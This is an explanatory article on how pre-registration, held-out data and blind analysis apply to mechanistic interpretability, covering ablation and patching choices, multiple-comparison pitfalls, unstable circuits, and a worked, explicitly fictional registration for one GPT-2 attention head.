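# Pre-registration and blind prediction in mechanistic interpretability: what confirmatory designs can and cannot establish

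## What are pre-registration and blind prediction?

In pre-registration, researchers write down what they expect to find and how they will analyse the results before they see the data, then deposit that record with a date that nobody can alter. A blind prediction is one that a person or method makes without access to the outcome or the true answer.

The logician Charles Peirce wrote in 1878 that an investigator should pose a hypothesis as a question before making the observations that test it. This advice eventually became law in medicine. A 1997 US statute led to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of medical trials that opened in 2000, and by 2005 a committee of leading medical editors refused to publish unregistered trials. Psychologists adopted pre-registration in the 2010s.

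Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of the internal parts that produce it. Networks have many parts and many of the experiments need few resources, so a researcher can try a lot of things before settling on an explanation. Pre-registration and blind prediction are two ways to test whether that explanation holds beyond the experiments that suggested it.

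### A circuit that completes a name

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word. Given the unfinished sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", it will usually continue with "Mary". To get this right, the model has to register in some way that John appears twice and then produce the other name. Interpretability researchers want to know which parts of the network do that. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a guide to one of the field's main techniques, uses this sentence to show how much results depend on the choice of prompts.

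A model of this kind is a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one word's position to another's, and a block of neurons, which transforms the information at each position. The model's activations are the numbers these parts compute while it processes a sentence. A component is any part that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as a layer, a head or a single neuron. A circuit is a set of connected components hypothesised to produce a particular behaviour. For the sentence about the milk, the hypothesis might be that some heads detect the repeated name and others, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the end.

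Single neurons often make poor components because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations at one point in the model as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It then reconstructs the activations from those features. Ideally, a feature matches something a person can recognise, such as "a name that has already occurred", and a researcher can then intervene on it as on any other component.

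The crudest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero, to its average over many sentences, or to its value on some other input. The researcher then measures how far the probability of "Mary" falls. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on an altered sentence in which Mary gives the milk, so that the right answer is "John", and saves the activations. She then runs the original sentence but replaces one head's output with the saved value. If the model's prediction shifts towards "John", that head's output carries information about who receives the milk. The store, the milk and the grammar are the same in both sentences, so they can't explain the shift.

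Copying from the altered sentence into the original one tests whether a component is necessary for the right answer, while copying from the original into the altered one tests whether it is sufficient to restore that answer. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads could produce the right answer alone, breaking one leaves the answer intact, but restoring one brings it back.

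To test the faithfulness of a whole proposed circuit, the researcher leaves its components alone, replaces the activations of everything else, and measures how much of the behaviour remains. If the full model scores "Mary" three points above "John" and the circuit alone scores it 2.7 points above, the circuit recovers 90 per cent of the behaviour. A high percentage supports the claim that these components suffice for the sentences tested. As Heimersheim and Nanda caution, it doesn't establish that the circuit is the smallest one that would suffice, or that it would work on other kinds of sentences.

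### Exploratory and confirmatory work

*The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard account of what pre-registration is for. It distinguishes postdiction, using data to generate a hypothesis about why something happened, from prediction, acquiring data to test an idea about what will happen. Postdiction corresponds to exploratory research and prediction to confirmatory research. The two differ in whether the data could have counted against the hypothesis.

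A researcher might ablate each of a model's 144 attention heads in turn, on a hundred sentences like the one about the milk, and find that one head matters more than the rest. She studies it, concludes that it copies the recipient's name, and offers the hundred sentences as evidence. But she built the hypothesis to fit those sentences, so they can't confirm it. *Preregistration of exploratory research*, an essay on biomedical science, calls it a logical fallacy to discover a phenomenon and confirm it in the same experiment. Her work becomes confirmatory when she fixes the hypothesis and the rule for passing, and then runs the test on new sentences.

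Statistical tests have the same requirement, though it is less obvious. A p-value is the probability of seeing data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. Researchers commonly treat a value below 0.05 as a discovery. If they tested 144 heads that had no effect, about seven would fall below 0.05 by chance. Nosek and colleagues point out that a p-value means little unless the reader knows how many tests the researcher ran, or would have run had the data looked different.

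Exploration is still valuable. Nosek and colleagues call it vital for discovery and say that registration is meant to make clear which work is exploratory and which is confirmatory. They suggest that laboratories where data are easy to collect treat every first experiment as exploratory and, when something interesting turns up, run it again with the existing design and analysis script as the registration. This suits interpretability well, but the repetition has to use new sentences or new networks. Repeating a psychology experiment brings in new participants, while rerunning the same script on the same network and sentences will usually give the same numbers.

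*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues, in reply to Nosek and colleagues, that pre-registration is not necessary for valid statistical inference. That narrow claim seems right. Keeping the design independent of the results protects a test, and a scrupulous researcher could do that without telling anyone. But readers can't verify that she did, and she may misremember it herself. Even honest people are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. A dated record lets both the researcher and her readers check what she planned.

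The word "confirmatory" has a second meaning in interpretability, which causes confusion. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory from confirmatory experiments by their purpose. In exploratory experiments, a researcher patches components one at a time, often across the whole model, to get an idea of which ones take part in a task. In confirmatory experiments, the researcher patches many components at once to check that a hypothesised circuit covers everything the task needs. They recommend doing this check on a wide range of sentences that vary everything the hypothesised circuit is supposed to respond to. They do not require the sentences to be new or the researcher to set a passing score beforehand.

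A check can be confirmatory in Heimersheim and Nanda's sense but exploratory in the statistical sense. A researcher might test a circuit, find that it recovers too little of the behaviour, add two heads, and test again on the same sentences until the score looks good. The last test looks like a confirmation, but she chose the circuit because it would pass. Conversely, Heimersheim and Nanda treat ablating a single head as a typical exploratory technique, but it is a confirmatory test in the statistical sense if the researcher registers a prediction and uses fresh sentences. Checking a circuit's coverage would be better called "verification", which would reserve "confirmatory" for tests of a fixed hypothesis on data not used to form it.

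### Four safeguards that are easy to confuse

Researchers can keep results from influencing their choices by holding out data, pre-registering, predicting blind or analysing blind. Each safeguard prevents a different error, and a study can use one without the others.

Held-out data are data that a researcher sets aside before exploring and uses only at the end. They guard against overfitting, which means mistaking the quirks of one sample for a general pattern. This practice has long been routine in machine learning. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers fit several models on a training set, choose one using a validation set, and score it once on a test set. If they adjust the model after a disappointing test score and score it again on the same data, the new score is no longer an unbiased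 estimate of performance on new data.

A test set does not, however, stop researchers from choosing the question that gives the most impressive result. Hofman and colleagues give an example from earlier work on predicting how often people will re-post a message on social media. A model that predicts whether a message will get at least ten re-posts can be right almost 100 per cent of the time, because so few messages get that many. With the same dataset and specification, a model that predicts the number of re-posts accounts for only about 35 per cent of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result without reporting any incorrect figures.

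Pre-registration addresses that error by stopping a researcher from choosing the hypothesis, the measure or the exclusions after seeing which choice makes the results look best, or at least by letting readers see that she did. Nosek and colleagues describe a researcher who predicts that a treatment will improve health, measures five health outcomes, and then decides that the one that improved was the relevant one. Someone studying a circuit has similar freedom in choosing the type of ablation, the measure of success and the test sentences.

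Registration also reveals failed experiments, provided that researchers report everything they registered. If a laboratory registers twenty experiments and only one succeeds, the success is probably luck, but readers can't tell that if the laboratory publishes only the success. Registration also doesn't fix a bad plan. A researcher could register a plan to try a series of exclusion rules until one gives a p-value below 0.05. Her test would be worthless, though anyone who read the plan could see why.

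Holding out data and pre-registering predictions work best together. Nosek and colleagues recommend exploring one part of a dataset freely, then registering the resulting predictions before looking at the rest.

Blind prediction addresses a problem that pre-registration can leave open, which is that the researcher may already know the answer. For example, a researcher can register the prediction that ablating a certain head will hurt name completion in a model where others have already shown that it does. The timestamp is genuine, but the prediction carries no risk of being wrong. Partial knowledge is harder to spot. Nosek and colleagues imagine a political scientist who registers a prediction about religiosity and volunteering without having looked at either variable. However, she has already seen in the same dataset that political ideology is associated with charitable giving, which is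 similar enough to hint at the result.

The remedy is for someone else to keep the answer from the analyst. In machine-learning competitions, as Hofman and colleagues explain, the organisers publish training data but keep the true outcomes of the test cases secret from the entrants. Interpretability allows a stronger version, the hidden-answer test. The organisers build or train a network with a mechanism or trained-in property that they know but don't reveal, and ask analysts to find it. This prevents the analyst, or whoever tuned the analyst's tools, from steering towards the known answer. It also lets researchers count how often a method is wrong, which they can rarely do with an ordinary network because nobody knows its true mechanism.

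In a blind analysis, the analyst works with the real data in disguised form, so that she can't tell which way the result is going. Stanford News (2015) reported that the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter, in a *Nature* essay, had called for other sciences to adopt the method. Garret Christensen, of the Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences, notes that particle physicists already knew the method, and quotes the essay's central requirement that researchers finish every analytical decision and debug every program before they see the results.

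People debugging an analysis look for mistakes when a result surprises them and stop when it matches what they expected, so the errors that remain tend to favour the hypothesis. Blind analysis prevents this. In the circuit example, a colleague could shuffle the labels that record whether a run had the suspected head removed or a randomly chosen one. The analyst would decide what to do about failed runs and odd sentences before the colleague restored the labels. *Flexible Yet Fair*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, notes that the procedure needs at least two people, one to manage the data and one to analyse them. The advantage is that the analyst can respond to problems that a plan written in advance would have missed.

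### What registration did in psychology and medicine

Nosek and colleagues, who advocate pre-registration, conceded in 2017 that there was not yet enough experimental evidence that it makes findings more reproducible. Most of the evidence comes from comparing registered studies with others, and these comparisons have obvious weaknesses.

In a registered report, a journal reviews a study's plan before any results exist and commits then to publishing the paper. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared registered reports with ordinary papers in psychology, looking at the first hypothesis tested in each. The results supported that hypothesis in 96 per cent of the 152 ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports.

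We can't credit the whole gap to registration, because a registered report also removes the journal's power to reject a dull result. Authors may also save their riskier hypotheses for a format that guarantees publication, and those who choose it may be more careful to begin with. When researchers matched 193 psychology studies that had been pre-registered, without acceptance in advance, to 193 similar studies that had not, the share of positive results was just under 70 per cent in both groups. This weakens the case that a timestamp alone changes what gets reported, although the pre-registered studies did have larger samples and more often included an advance calculation of the sample size needed.

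*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published in 2000 or later. All of the later trials had registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

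Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the drop. Ordinary heart care improved over the period, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute took a more direct part in running the later trials. They also counted a trial as registered if it entered the registry at any time before publication. According to their table, 18 of the 25 later trials started before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so most could not have been registered there before they began. Registering a trial already under way is a much weaker commitment than registering it before the first patient enrolls.

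Investigators reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome in 12 of the 25 registered trials, a count that doesn't depend on comparing two eras. If they had been free to pick the main outcome at the end, they could have announced a success in almost half of these trials.

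## How can a circuit analysis find what is not there?

The investigators in those heart trials could have chosen among several cardiovascular measures. Someone looking for a circuit has far more options and can try most of them quickly. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ablated every attention head in a small language model, with controls, in under three and a half minutes on one ordinary processor.

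With that much freedom, an analyst can pick the best of many noisy results and mistake it for a discovery. She can also find a real, repeatable effect but misidentify its cause. Pre-registration does a lot to prevent the first error but much less to prevent the second.

### The choices open to an analyst

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers had usually found circuits. They chose a behaviour, a set of prompts (input texts) that produced it and a metric, decided how finely to divide the network, and patched repeatedly to remove everything unnecessary. They then repeated the process with slightly different prompts or parts "until they are satisfied with the explanation". This is a sensible way to explore, but it means researchers stop searching when the result looks right.

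The analyst's main choices are:

- the prompts, including the altered ones that supply replacement activations;
- the size of a component, from a whole layer down to a single neuron or learned feature, and whether to intervene on the component itself or only on its connection to one other component;
- the replacement value in an ablation, which can be zero, an average, random noise or the value from another prompt;
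- the token positions, since a model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and the analyst can ablate a head at all of them or only at some;
- the metric, such as the share of right answers, the probability of the right answer, or the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers;
- the cut-off, which sets how large an effect must be for a component to stay in the circuit, and so how big the circuit is.

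Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They describe a method by six choices, and the options they list for each give 384 combinations in total, not counting the choice of prompts, metric or cut-off. Some combinations make no sense, but an analyst who tries only a few has a good chance of finding one that makes the circuit look good.

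Miller and colleagues then re-tested the best-known circuit, which completes names in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Its discoverers had ablated the heads outside the circuit by replacing them with their averages at specific token positions, and reported that the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the full model's preference for the right name. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole heads, the score rose substantially. It fell when they ablated at every token position, and also when they used values from another prompt instead of averages, although the latter difference was statistically clear only for whole heads. Depending on the combination of methods, the score could fall below 0 per cent, meaning the circuit alone preferred the wrong name, or exceed 100 per cent, meaning it preferred the right name more strongly than the full model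 did.

The circuit's score even depended on whether one averaged across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 points on one prompt and 1 point on another, while the circuit's gap is 2 points on each. Averaging the gaps first gives the circuit 4 points out of 5, or 80 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50 and 200, which average 125 per cent. The circuit's discoverers had averaged first, which gives the lower score. Miller and colleagues also found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and that on a few it scored tens of thousands of per cent.

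Some of these differences come from the choice of ablation rather than from mistakes. Setting a component's output to zero removes all the information it carries, including any information that a name should come next. Replacing the output with an average over similar sentences keeps that information and removes only the information about which name it should be. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation therefore partly defines the task the circuit must perform. They checked this on tiny networks compiled from known programs, where an earlier comparison had found that three automated search methods failed to recover the whole circuit. All three recovered it perfectly once the correct circuit was defined using the same kind of ablation as the search.

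So an analyst can defend either choice. The trouble starts when she runs both and then decides which question she was asking.

### The best of 144 heads

Searching through many components can mislead an analyst even if she never changes her method. Suppose that none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matters for some task, meaning that ablating any one of them leaves the metric unchanged on average across all possible prompts. Ablating a head will still raise or lower the metric on a particular prompt, so the average change over 100 prompts will rarely be exactly zero. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, their average has a standard error of 0.05 points, which is roughly how far it will typically be from the true value of zero.

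The researcher now tests each head for a drop in performance at the 5 per cent level. About seven heads (144 × 0.05 = 7.2) should pass by chance. If the errors for different heads are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 99.9 per cent.

She will also be most interested in the head with the largest effect. The largest of 144 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.6 standard errors above the mean, which here is a drop of 0.13 points. Anyone who saw only this head would calculate a p-value of about 0.005 and think it strong evidence.

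In practice, the researcher tests all the heads on the same prompts, so the results are not independent. The expected number of false positives is still 7.2, but they tend to come in clusters, and the largest effect is usually somewhat smaller than it would be if the results were independent.

She could require stronger evidence for each head. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, which here means a drop of about 3.4 standard errors, and keeps the chance of any false positive below 5 per cent. But she has to count every test she ran, which comes to 1,728 if she also tried three metrics and four replacement values for each head.

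Measuring the winning head again on the same prompts will give her 0.13 again. When Huang reran the complete analysis, the new result files matched the old ones byte for byte, apart from the time stamp. That is good evidence that the code is reproducible, but it doesn't show whether a head matters. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the prompts she already has, would not solve the problem either. The interval would run from about 0.03 to 0.23 and exclude zero, because it starts from an estimate she selected for being large.

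On 100 fresh prompts, the same head has an expected effect of zero and only a 5 per cent chance of passing. If a head does matter, the fresh prompts also give an estimate of its effect that the selection hasn't inflated. She still has to limit how many heads she re-tests, because if she re-tests seven useless ones, the chance that at least one passes again is about 30 per cent. Results on fresh prompts also apply only to this network, not to others trained in the same way.

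### The precedent in brain imaging

Neuroscientists met the same problem when they searched brain scans for regions that respond to a task. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) called it double dipping, which means using the same data to choose what to analyse and then to analyse it. They ran widely used analyses on pure noise and found that spurious effects could appear. The journalist Begley, in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer*, reported that they had found the error at least once in 57 of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. Some of the effects in those 57 papers may have been large enough to survive a proper test, so the papers did not necessarily all reach false conclusions.

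A simulation on the website of the MRC CBU, a British brain-research unit, shows how hard the error can be to spot. The simulated region responds equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. The analyst selects the region by finding places where A exceeds D, and then compares A with B. Although this is a different comparison from the one she used for selection, the selection still favours places where noise happened to raise A, so A appears to exceed B, with p below 0.01. The false difference disappears when she uses independent data to select the region.

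An interpretability researcher does the same thing if she picks heads by their effect on one metric and then "confirms" them with another metric on the same prompts. Discarding data can also make her analysis circular. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* counts removing outliers as circular analysis when the reason for removing them is related to the outcome. An example would be dropping the prompts on which a circuit fails and then reporting its faithfulness on the rest.

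Huang avoided this by splitting the data before measuring any head. Each prompt gave GPT-2 small four words and then repeated the first three, so the correct next word was the fourth. Huang used 100 prompts to choose the five heads with the largest effects and another 100 to test them. On the test prompts, ablating one of the five cut the probability of the correct word by about a third on average. None of 1,000 randomly chosen sets of five heads had as large an average effect.

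The ranking of all 144 heads was also almost the same in the two halves (rank correlation 0.974). So a hundred prompts were enough to rank heads on this simple, uniform task, and choosing and testing heads on the same half would probably have done little harm. The example with 144 useless heads is a worst case. A real study comes closer to it when the true effects are small compared with the noise, and the researcher can't tell whether they are without a second sample.

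### Circuits that change with the sample

The noise matters more when researchers search for individual connections. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 of them, and patching them one at a time is slow, so many researchers estimate each connection's effect from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in an internal value. They average the estimates over the prompts and keep the highest-scoring connections.

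Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much this procedure depends on the sample. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. With the gradient estimates, the variation was often larger than the average.

Next they searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a larger model from Meta, on three standard language tasks. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from each set of prompts and repeated the search on each sample. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. The average overlap was 0.561, which for two circuits of 20 connections each would mean about 14 in common.

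The bootstrap may cause part of this instability. A bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and leaves out more than a third of the originals, so it contains less variety than a new sample of the same size. The overlap rose to 0.790 when Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets instead, and to 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 under the bootstrap for calling a circuit stable.

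Changing the method had a much larger effect than changing the sample. On one task, an instruction-tuned version of Llama had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Méloux and colleagues changed both the replacement value and the way they combined scores across prompts. The two resulting circuits had 28 and 10 connections and shared three, an overlap of 0.086. Yet they were about equally faithful, disagreeing with the full model on 19 and 20 per cent of prompts. An analyst who ran only one of these searches would have had no reason to suspect that the other would find a different circuit.

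For name completion in the same model, the overlap fell as low as 0.071, which is one shared connection out of 14. That figure is weaker evidence, because both circuits disagreed with the full model on 69 per cent of prompts, and it's not surprising that two inaccurate circuits differ from each other.

Méloux and colleagues tested only one family of gradient methods, and they counted every connection equally. Their measure could therefore make a circuit look unstable even if its important connections stayed the same and only minor ones changed.

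### Real effects with the wrong explanation

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain that appeared to respond. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its trained weights with random numbers. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, many patterns in the random network's activations correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05).

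Correcting for multiple tests removes those correlations, but not a more serious problem that the paper demonstrates with probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. With 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than chance. But when the experimenters randomised the network 100 times and trained new probes on each version, they could not statistically distinguish any layer of the trained network from the randomised versions.

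The probes were right that the activations contained information about sentiment. But a random network also preserves much of the information in its input words, and the words of a film review are strong evidence of whether the reviewer liked the film. A comparison with random networks can separate what the trained network has computed from what was already in its input, which a comparison with guessing can't do. When the experimenters repeated the test with parts of speech, the middle layers of the trained BERT did beat the random ones, so the stricter test doesn't reject every result.

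Ablation has a similar weakness. Removing a component's output takes away whatever it computed, but it also disturbs every later part of the network, and that disturbance alone might cause the damage. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, separated the two effects in an image classifier. For each block, they calculated the change that ablation makes to the activations, then applied a change of the same size at the same place, with its values shuffled so that it no longer corresponded to what the block had computed.

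In the smallest of three versions of MambaVision, removing the block that seemed most important lowered accuracy on 50,000 images by 1.13 percentage points. A shuffled version of the same change lowered it by at least as much. Averaged over all 12 blocks, the difference between real and shuffled ablation had a 90 per cent confidence interval of −0.044 to +0.016 points. In two other image classifiers, real ablation of some blocks lowered accuracy more than shuffled ablation did, by up to 4.2 points in one and 1.0 in the other, so the comparison can detect a block's specific contribution.

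MambaVision's attention blocks matter collectively, in a way that ablating them one by one doesn't reveal. Removing any one of them does little harm, which leaves little room for a difference. The specific part of that harm, as a share of the total, was about as large as in one of the two comparison networks, though much smaller than in the other. When Kousar and Zia removed all six blocks together, accuracy fell by about seven times the sum of the individual losses, far more than under matched shuffled changes.

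Sometimes an ablation removes the wrong thing. In GPT-2, each head computes its own output, and a later step mixes the outputs of all the heads in a layer. To ablate one head, the code has to intervene before the mixing. While auditing existing code, Huang found that it intervened after the mixing. It set one twelfth of the mixed output to zero and attributed the result to a single head, although that twelfth contained contributions from all twelve heads.

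Huang measured all 144 heads both ways on the copying task. The two sets of effects were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.057, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads had none in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the same model, the correlation was 0.001. The faulty code ran without errors and produced a plausible ranking, so its output would not have alerted the analyst.

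A poor metric can also produce a false finding. Huang tested whether the five heads chosen with the correct method were specific to copying by comparing their effects on copying and simple addition. GPT-2 small got 99.5 per cent of the copying prompts right and none of the additions. Its accuracy on addition could not fall any further, so if Huang had measured accuracy, any damage from ablating the heads would have looked specific to copying. Huang therefore measured the log probability the model gave to the right answer, which can fall even when the model's answer is already wrong. On that measure, the heads had a larger effect on copying than on addition, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078).

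### Which errors would registration remove?

Pre-registration stops analysts from choosing the most flattering faithfulness score if the plan names one ablation method, one metric and one way of averaging. It also guards against picking the best of 144 heads when that head scored well by chance, if the plan names the head and requires testing it on new prompts. Fixing the sample size stops analysts from adding prompts until the p-value falls below 0.05.

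Huang's specificity result had a p-value of 0.078, close enough to the usual threshold to tempt a researcher to collect a little more data. Huang instead committed in advance to a single rerun with 500 prompts. The difference shrank by more than half and the p-value rose to 0.274.

Kousar and Zia similarly committed to what would count as no difference, setting the limit at 0.10 percentage points after a pilot with one shuffle per block and before the main runs with ten. This mattered because three blocks in the largest MambaVision had appeared to make a specific contribution with one shuffle, and the effect shrank in all three with ten. Later, in response to reviewers, they added a second limit that accounted for how little damage the blocks did. They say readers should treat this second limit as descriptive because they chose it after the first analysis.

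Registration helps less when the circuit changes with the method. It stops the analyst from choosing the circuit she likes best, but the one she registers still depends on settings she could reasonably have chosen differently. To address this, she would have to register several settings and report how much the resulting circuits agree.

Pre-registration does not correct a faulty intervention. Suppose a researcher had used the faulty code that Huang found, picked the top five heads, and registered the prediction that ablating them would hurt copying more than ablating random heads, on new prompts and with the same code. The prediction might well have passed, because zeroing the wrong numbers can have effects just as repeatable as zeroing the right ones. The registration would then have made a false claim about those heads more convincing. A registered prediction that a probe will beat guessing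 has the same problem if a probe on a random network could also beat guessing. So does a prediction that ablating a head will reduce copying accuracy but not addition accuracy, when the model can't add.

A plan can include checks for these problems, but only if the researcher has thought of them. She can require the probe to score higher than it does on random networks, or the ablation to do more damage than a shuffled change of the same size. To check the code, Huang wrote tests that run before the experiment and confirm that the intervention zeroes one head's values without changing the others, and that the original output returns when the intervention is switched off.

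## What must be written down before the experiment?

A good registration lets a stranger run the experiment and decide whether the prediction passed without asking the author anything. "We predict that this head is important for name completion" is too vague for that, because it doesn't specify the network, the sentences, what the author will do to the head, or how small an effect would count as a failed prediction.

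*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) provides a detailed template for studies that treat language models as participants in behavioural experiments, and most of it also applies to mechanistic interpretability. Under this template, the researcher records the exact version of the model, the full text of every prompt, the outcome measure, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it. She also records how many prompts and models she tried before choosing the ones she registered. A claim about a circuit also needs a precise description of the intervention, a control, and a check that the intervention worked.

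### A registration for one attention head

Suppose a researcher has ablated all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 100 pilot prompts and suspects that head 10.4 (layer 10, head 4, both counted from zero) helps the model complete names. She claims that replacing this head's output with its average lowers the model's preference for the correct name by at least 0.5 logits on sentence templates she hasn't used before.

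A logit is the raw score that a model gives a candidate next word before it turns the scores into probabilities. She measures preference as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. If this difference falls by 0.5, the odds of the correct name against the other fall by about 40 per cent.

Her registration might read as follows. The example is fictional, including the head's role and the pilot results.

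| Item | Registered text |
|---|---|
| Network | GPT-2 small, with the hash of its weight file and the software versions. |
| Pilot history | 144 heads, 100 prompts from four templates, two replacement values (zero and the average), one metric. Head 10.4 had the largest drop, 1.2 logits. |
| Prompts | 77 sentences, each from a different new template, plus 20 reserves in a fixed order. Full text attached. |
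| Component | Head 10.4, at every token position. |
| Intervention | Before the layer mixes its heads, replace the head's output with its average over all tokens in the pilot prompts. |
| Metric | The drop: the logit gap between the correct name and the other name in the intact model, minus the same gap after the intervention. |
| Control | The same intervention on head 10.7. In the pilot, ablating it changed the layer's output by the amount closest to head 10.4's. |
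| Prediction | A mean drop of at least 0.5, probably about 1.0, and larger than the control's. |
| Pass | The lower one-sided 95 per cent confidence limit is above 0.5 for the mean drop, and above 0 for the mean difference from the control. |
| Fail | The upper one-sided 95 per cent confidence limit for the mean drop is below 0.5. |
| Validity gates | Unscoreable if the code changes any other head in the layer, if the intact model prefers the correct name on fewer than 70 of the 77 sentences, or if the ablation changes the top prediction on more than 5 per cent of 500 unrelated sentences. |
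| Exclusions | Before running the model, swap any sentence in which a name takes more than one token for the next reserve. No other exclusions. |
| Stopping rule | Run all 77 sentences once. Look at no results before the last one, and add no sentences afterwards. |
| Amendments | Before the run, add dated changes and keep the old text. After it, correct only coding errors, and report the results both ways. |
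| Conclusions | Pass: the head contributes at least 0.5 logits in this network on sentences of this kind. Fail: it does not. Large drop, but no clear difference from the control: ablation does damage in this layer, with no evidence that this head is special. Anything else: unresolved. |

Head 10.4 had the largest drop of 144 heads in the pilot, so the researcher predicts a smaller drop on new sentences. The pilot history should also list any published work she has read on the same behaviour, in case it gave her the answer.

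The control comes from the same layer because some layers are more sensitive than others. When Huang drew random heads from the same layers as the five selected ones, ablating them lowered the log probability of the correct word by 0.051 on average, compared with 0.029 for heads drawn from anywhere in the network. Both figures are far below the 0.412 for the selected heads, but a control from an insensitive layer would have been easier to beat. A stricter plan would require head 10.4 to beat all eleven other heads in its layer.

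### How many sentences?

The number 77 comes from a standard calculation. In the pilot, the drop varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, so the mean of *n* prompts has a standard error of 1.5/√*n*. A one-sided 5 per cent test counts the mean as greater than zero if it exceeds 1.645 standard errors. For the mean to clear that line 90 per cent of the time, the true drop must lie another 1.282 standard errors above it. If the true drop is 0.5, then

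0.5 = (1.645 + 1.282) × 1.5/√*n*

and so

*n* = (2.927 × 1.5 / 0.5)² ≈ 77.

This gives the researcher a 90 per cent chance of showing that the head has any effect if the true drop is 0.5 logits. But she claims that the drop is at least 0.5, which is harder to show. With 77 sentences the standard error is 0.17, so the observed mean has to exceed about 0.28 to rule out zero and about 0.78 to rule out everything below 0.5. If the true drop were exactly 0.5, she would pass the second test only 5 per cent of the time. If it were 1.0, as she expects, she would pass 90 per cent of the time. For the same chance at a true drop of 0.7, she would need about 480 sentences.

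The test would be easier to pass if she required only that the observed mean reach 0.5, but a head with a true effect of 0.4 would then pass more than a quarter of the time.

A mean below about 0.22 would count against her hypothesis, because the upper confidence limit would then fall below 0.5. If the head does nothing, she has a 90 per cent chance of getting such a result. This chance is worth calculating in any plan, because a small study can easily have too little data to contradict a false hypothesis.

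This calculation depends on the standard deviation from the pilot. If the true value is 2.0, reaching the same power takes 137 sentences. The comparison with the control needs its own calculation. If the drops from the two heads vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, their difference also has a standard deviation of 1.5, and 77 sentences are enough to detect a difference of 0.5 logits. If the drops are uncorrelated, it takes 154 sentences.

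The calculation also treats the sentences as independent, so each one has its own template. She would learn much less from seventy-seven variations on the sentence about the milk.

### When the experiment itself fails

A prediction can fail because it is wrong or because the experiment didn't work. Validity gates distinguish these cases by adding a third verdict, "unscoreable", for when the experiment didn't work.

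Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, used two kinds of gate. They trained small language models that learned to follow a girl's name with "she", as in "Sue cried because", and later lost the rule. One of their measures was the model's preference for "she" over "he". They gated this instrument by discarding it for any training run in which the preference never reached a set level, since a measure that had never detected the rule could hardly show when the model lost it.

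They also edited the training text to weaken the rule, and voided a prediction if the edit damaged unrelated abilities. One edit weakened the rule as predicted, but they didn't count it as a success because it also damaged two unrelated abilities in two of the three training runs.

An author who writes gates after seeing the results can use them to discard her failures. Even if she writes them beforehand, they should be able to void a success as easily as a failure. In the registration for head 10.4, the gates depend on the code, the intact model and some unrelated sentences, not on the size of the drop.

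A gate can also exclude most of a study. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examined how circuits in GPT-2 small change with the choice of analysis. No circuit met its acceptance rule in 52.3 per cent of 15,840 combinations of methods, and this rate varied with the metric. The researchers had noticed this variation in a small trial and disclosed it before they fixed the plan.

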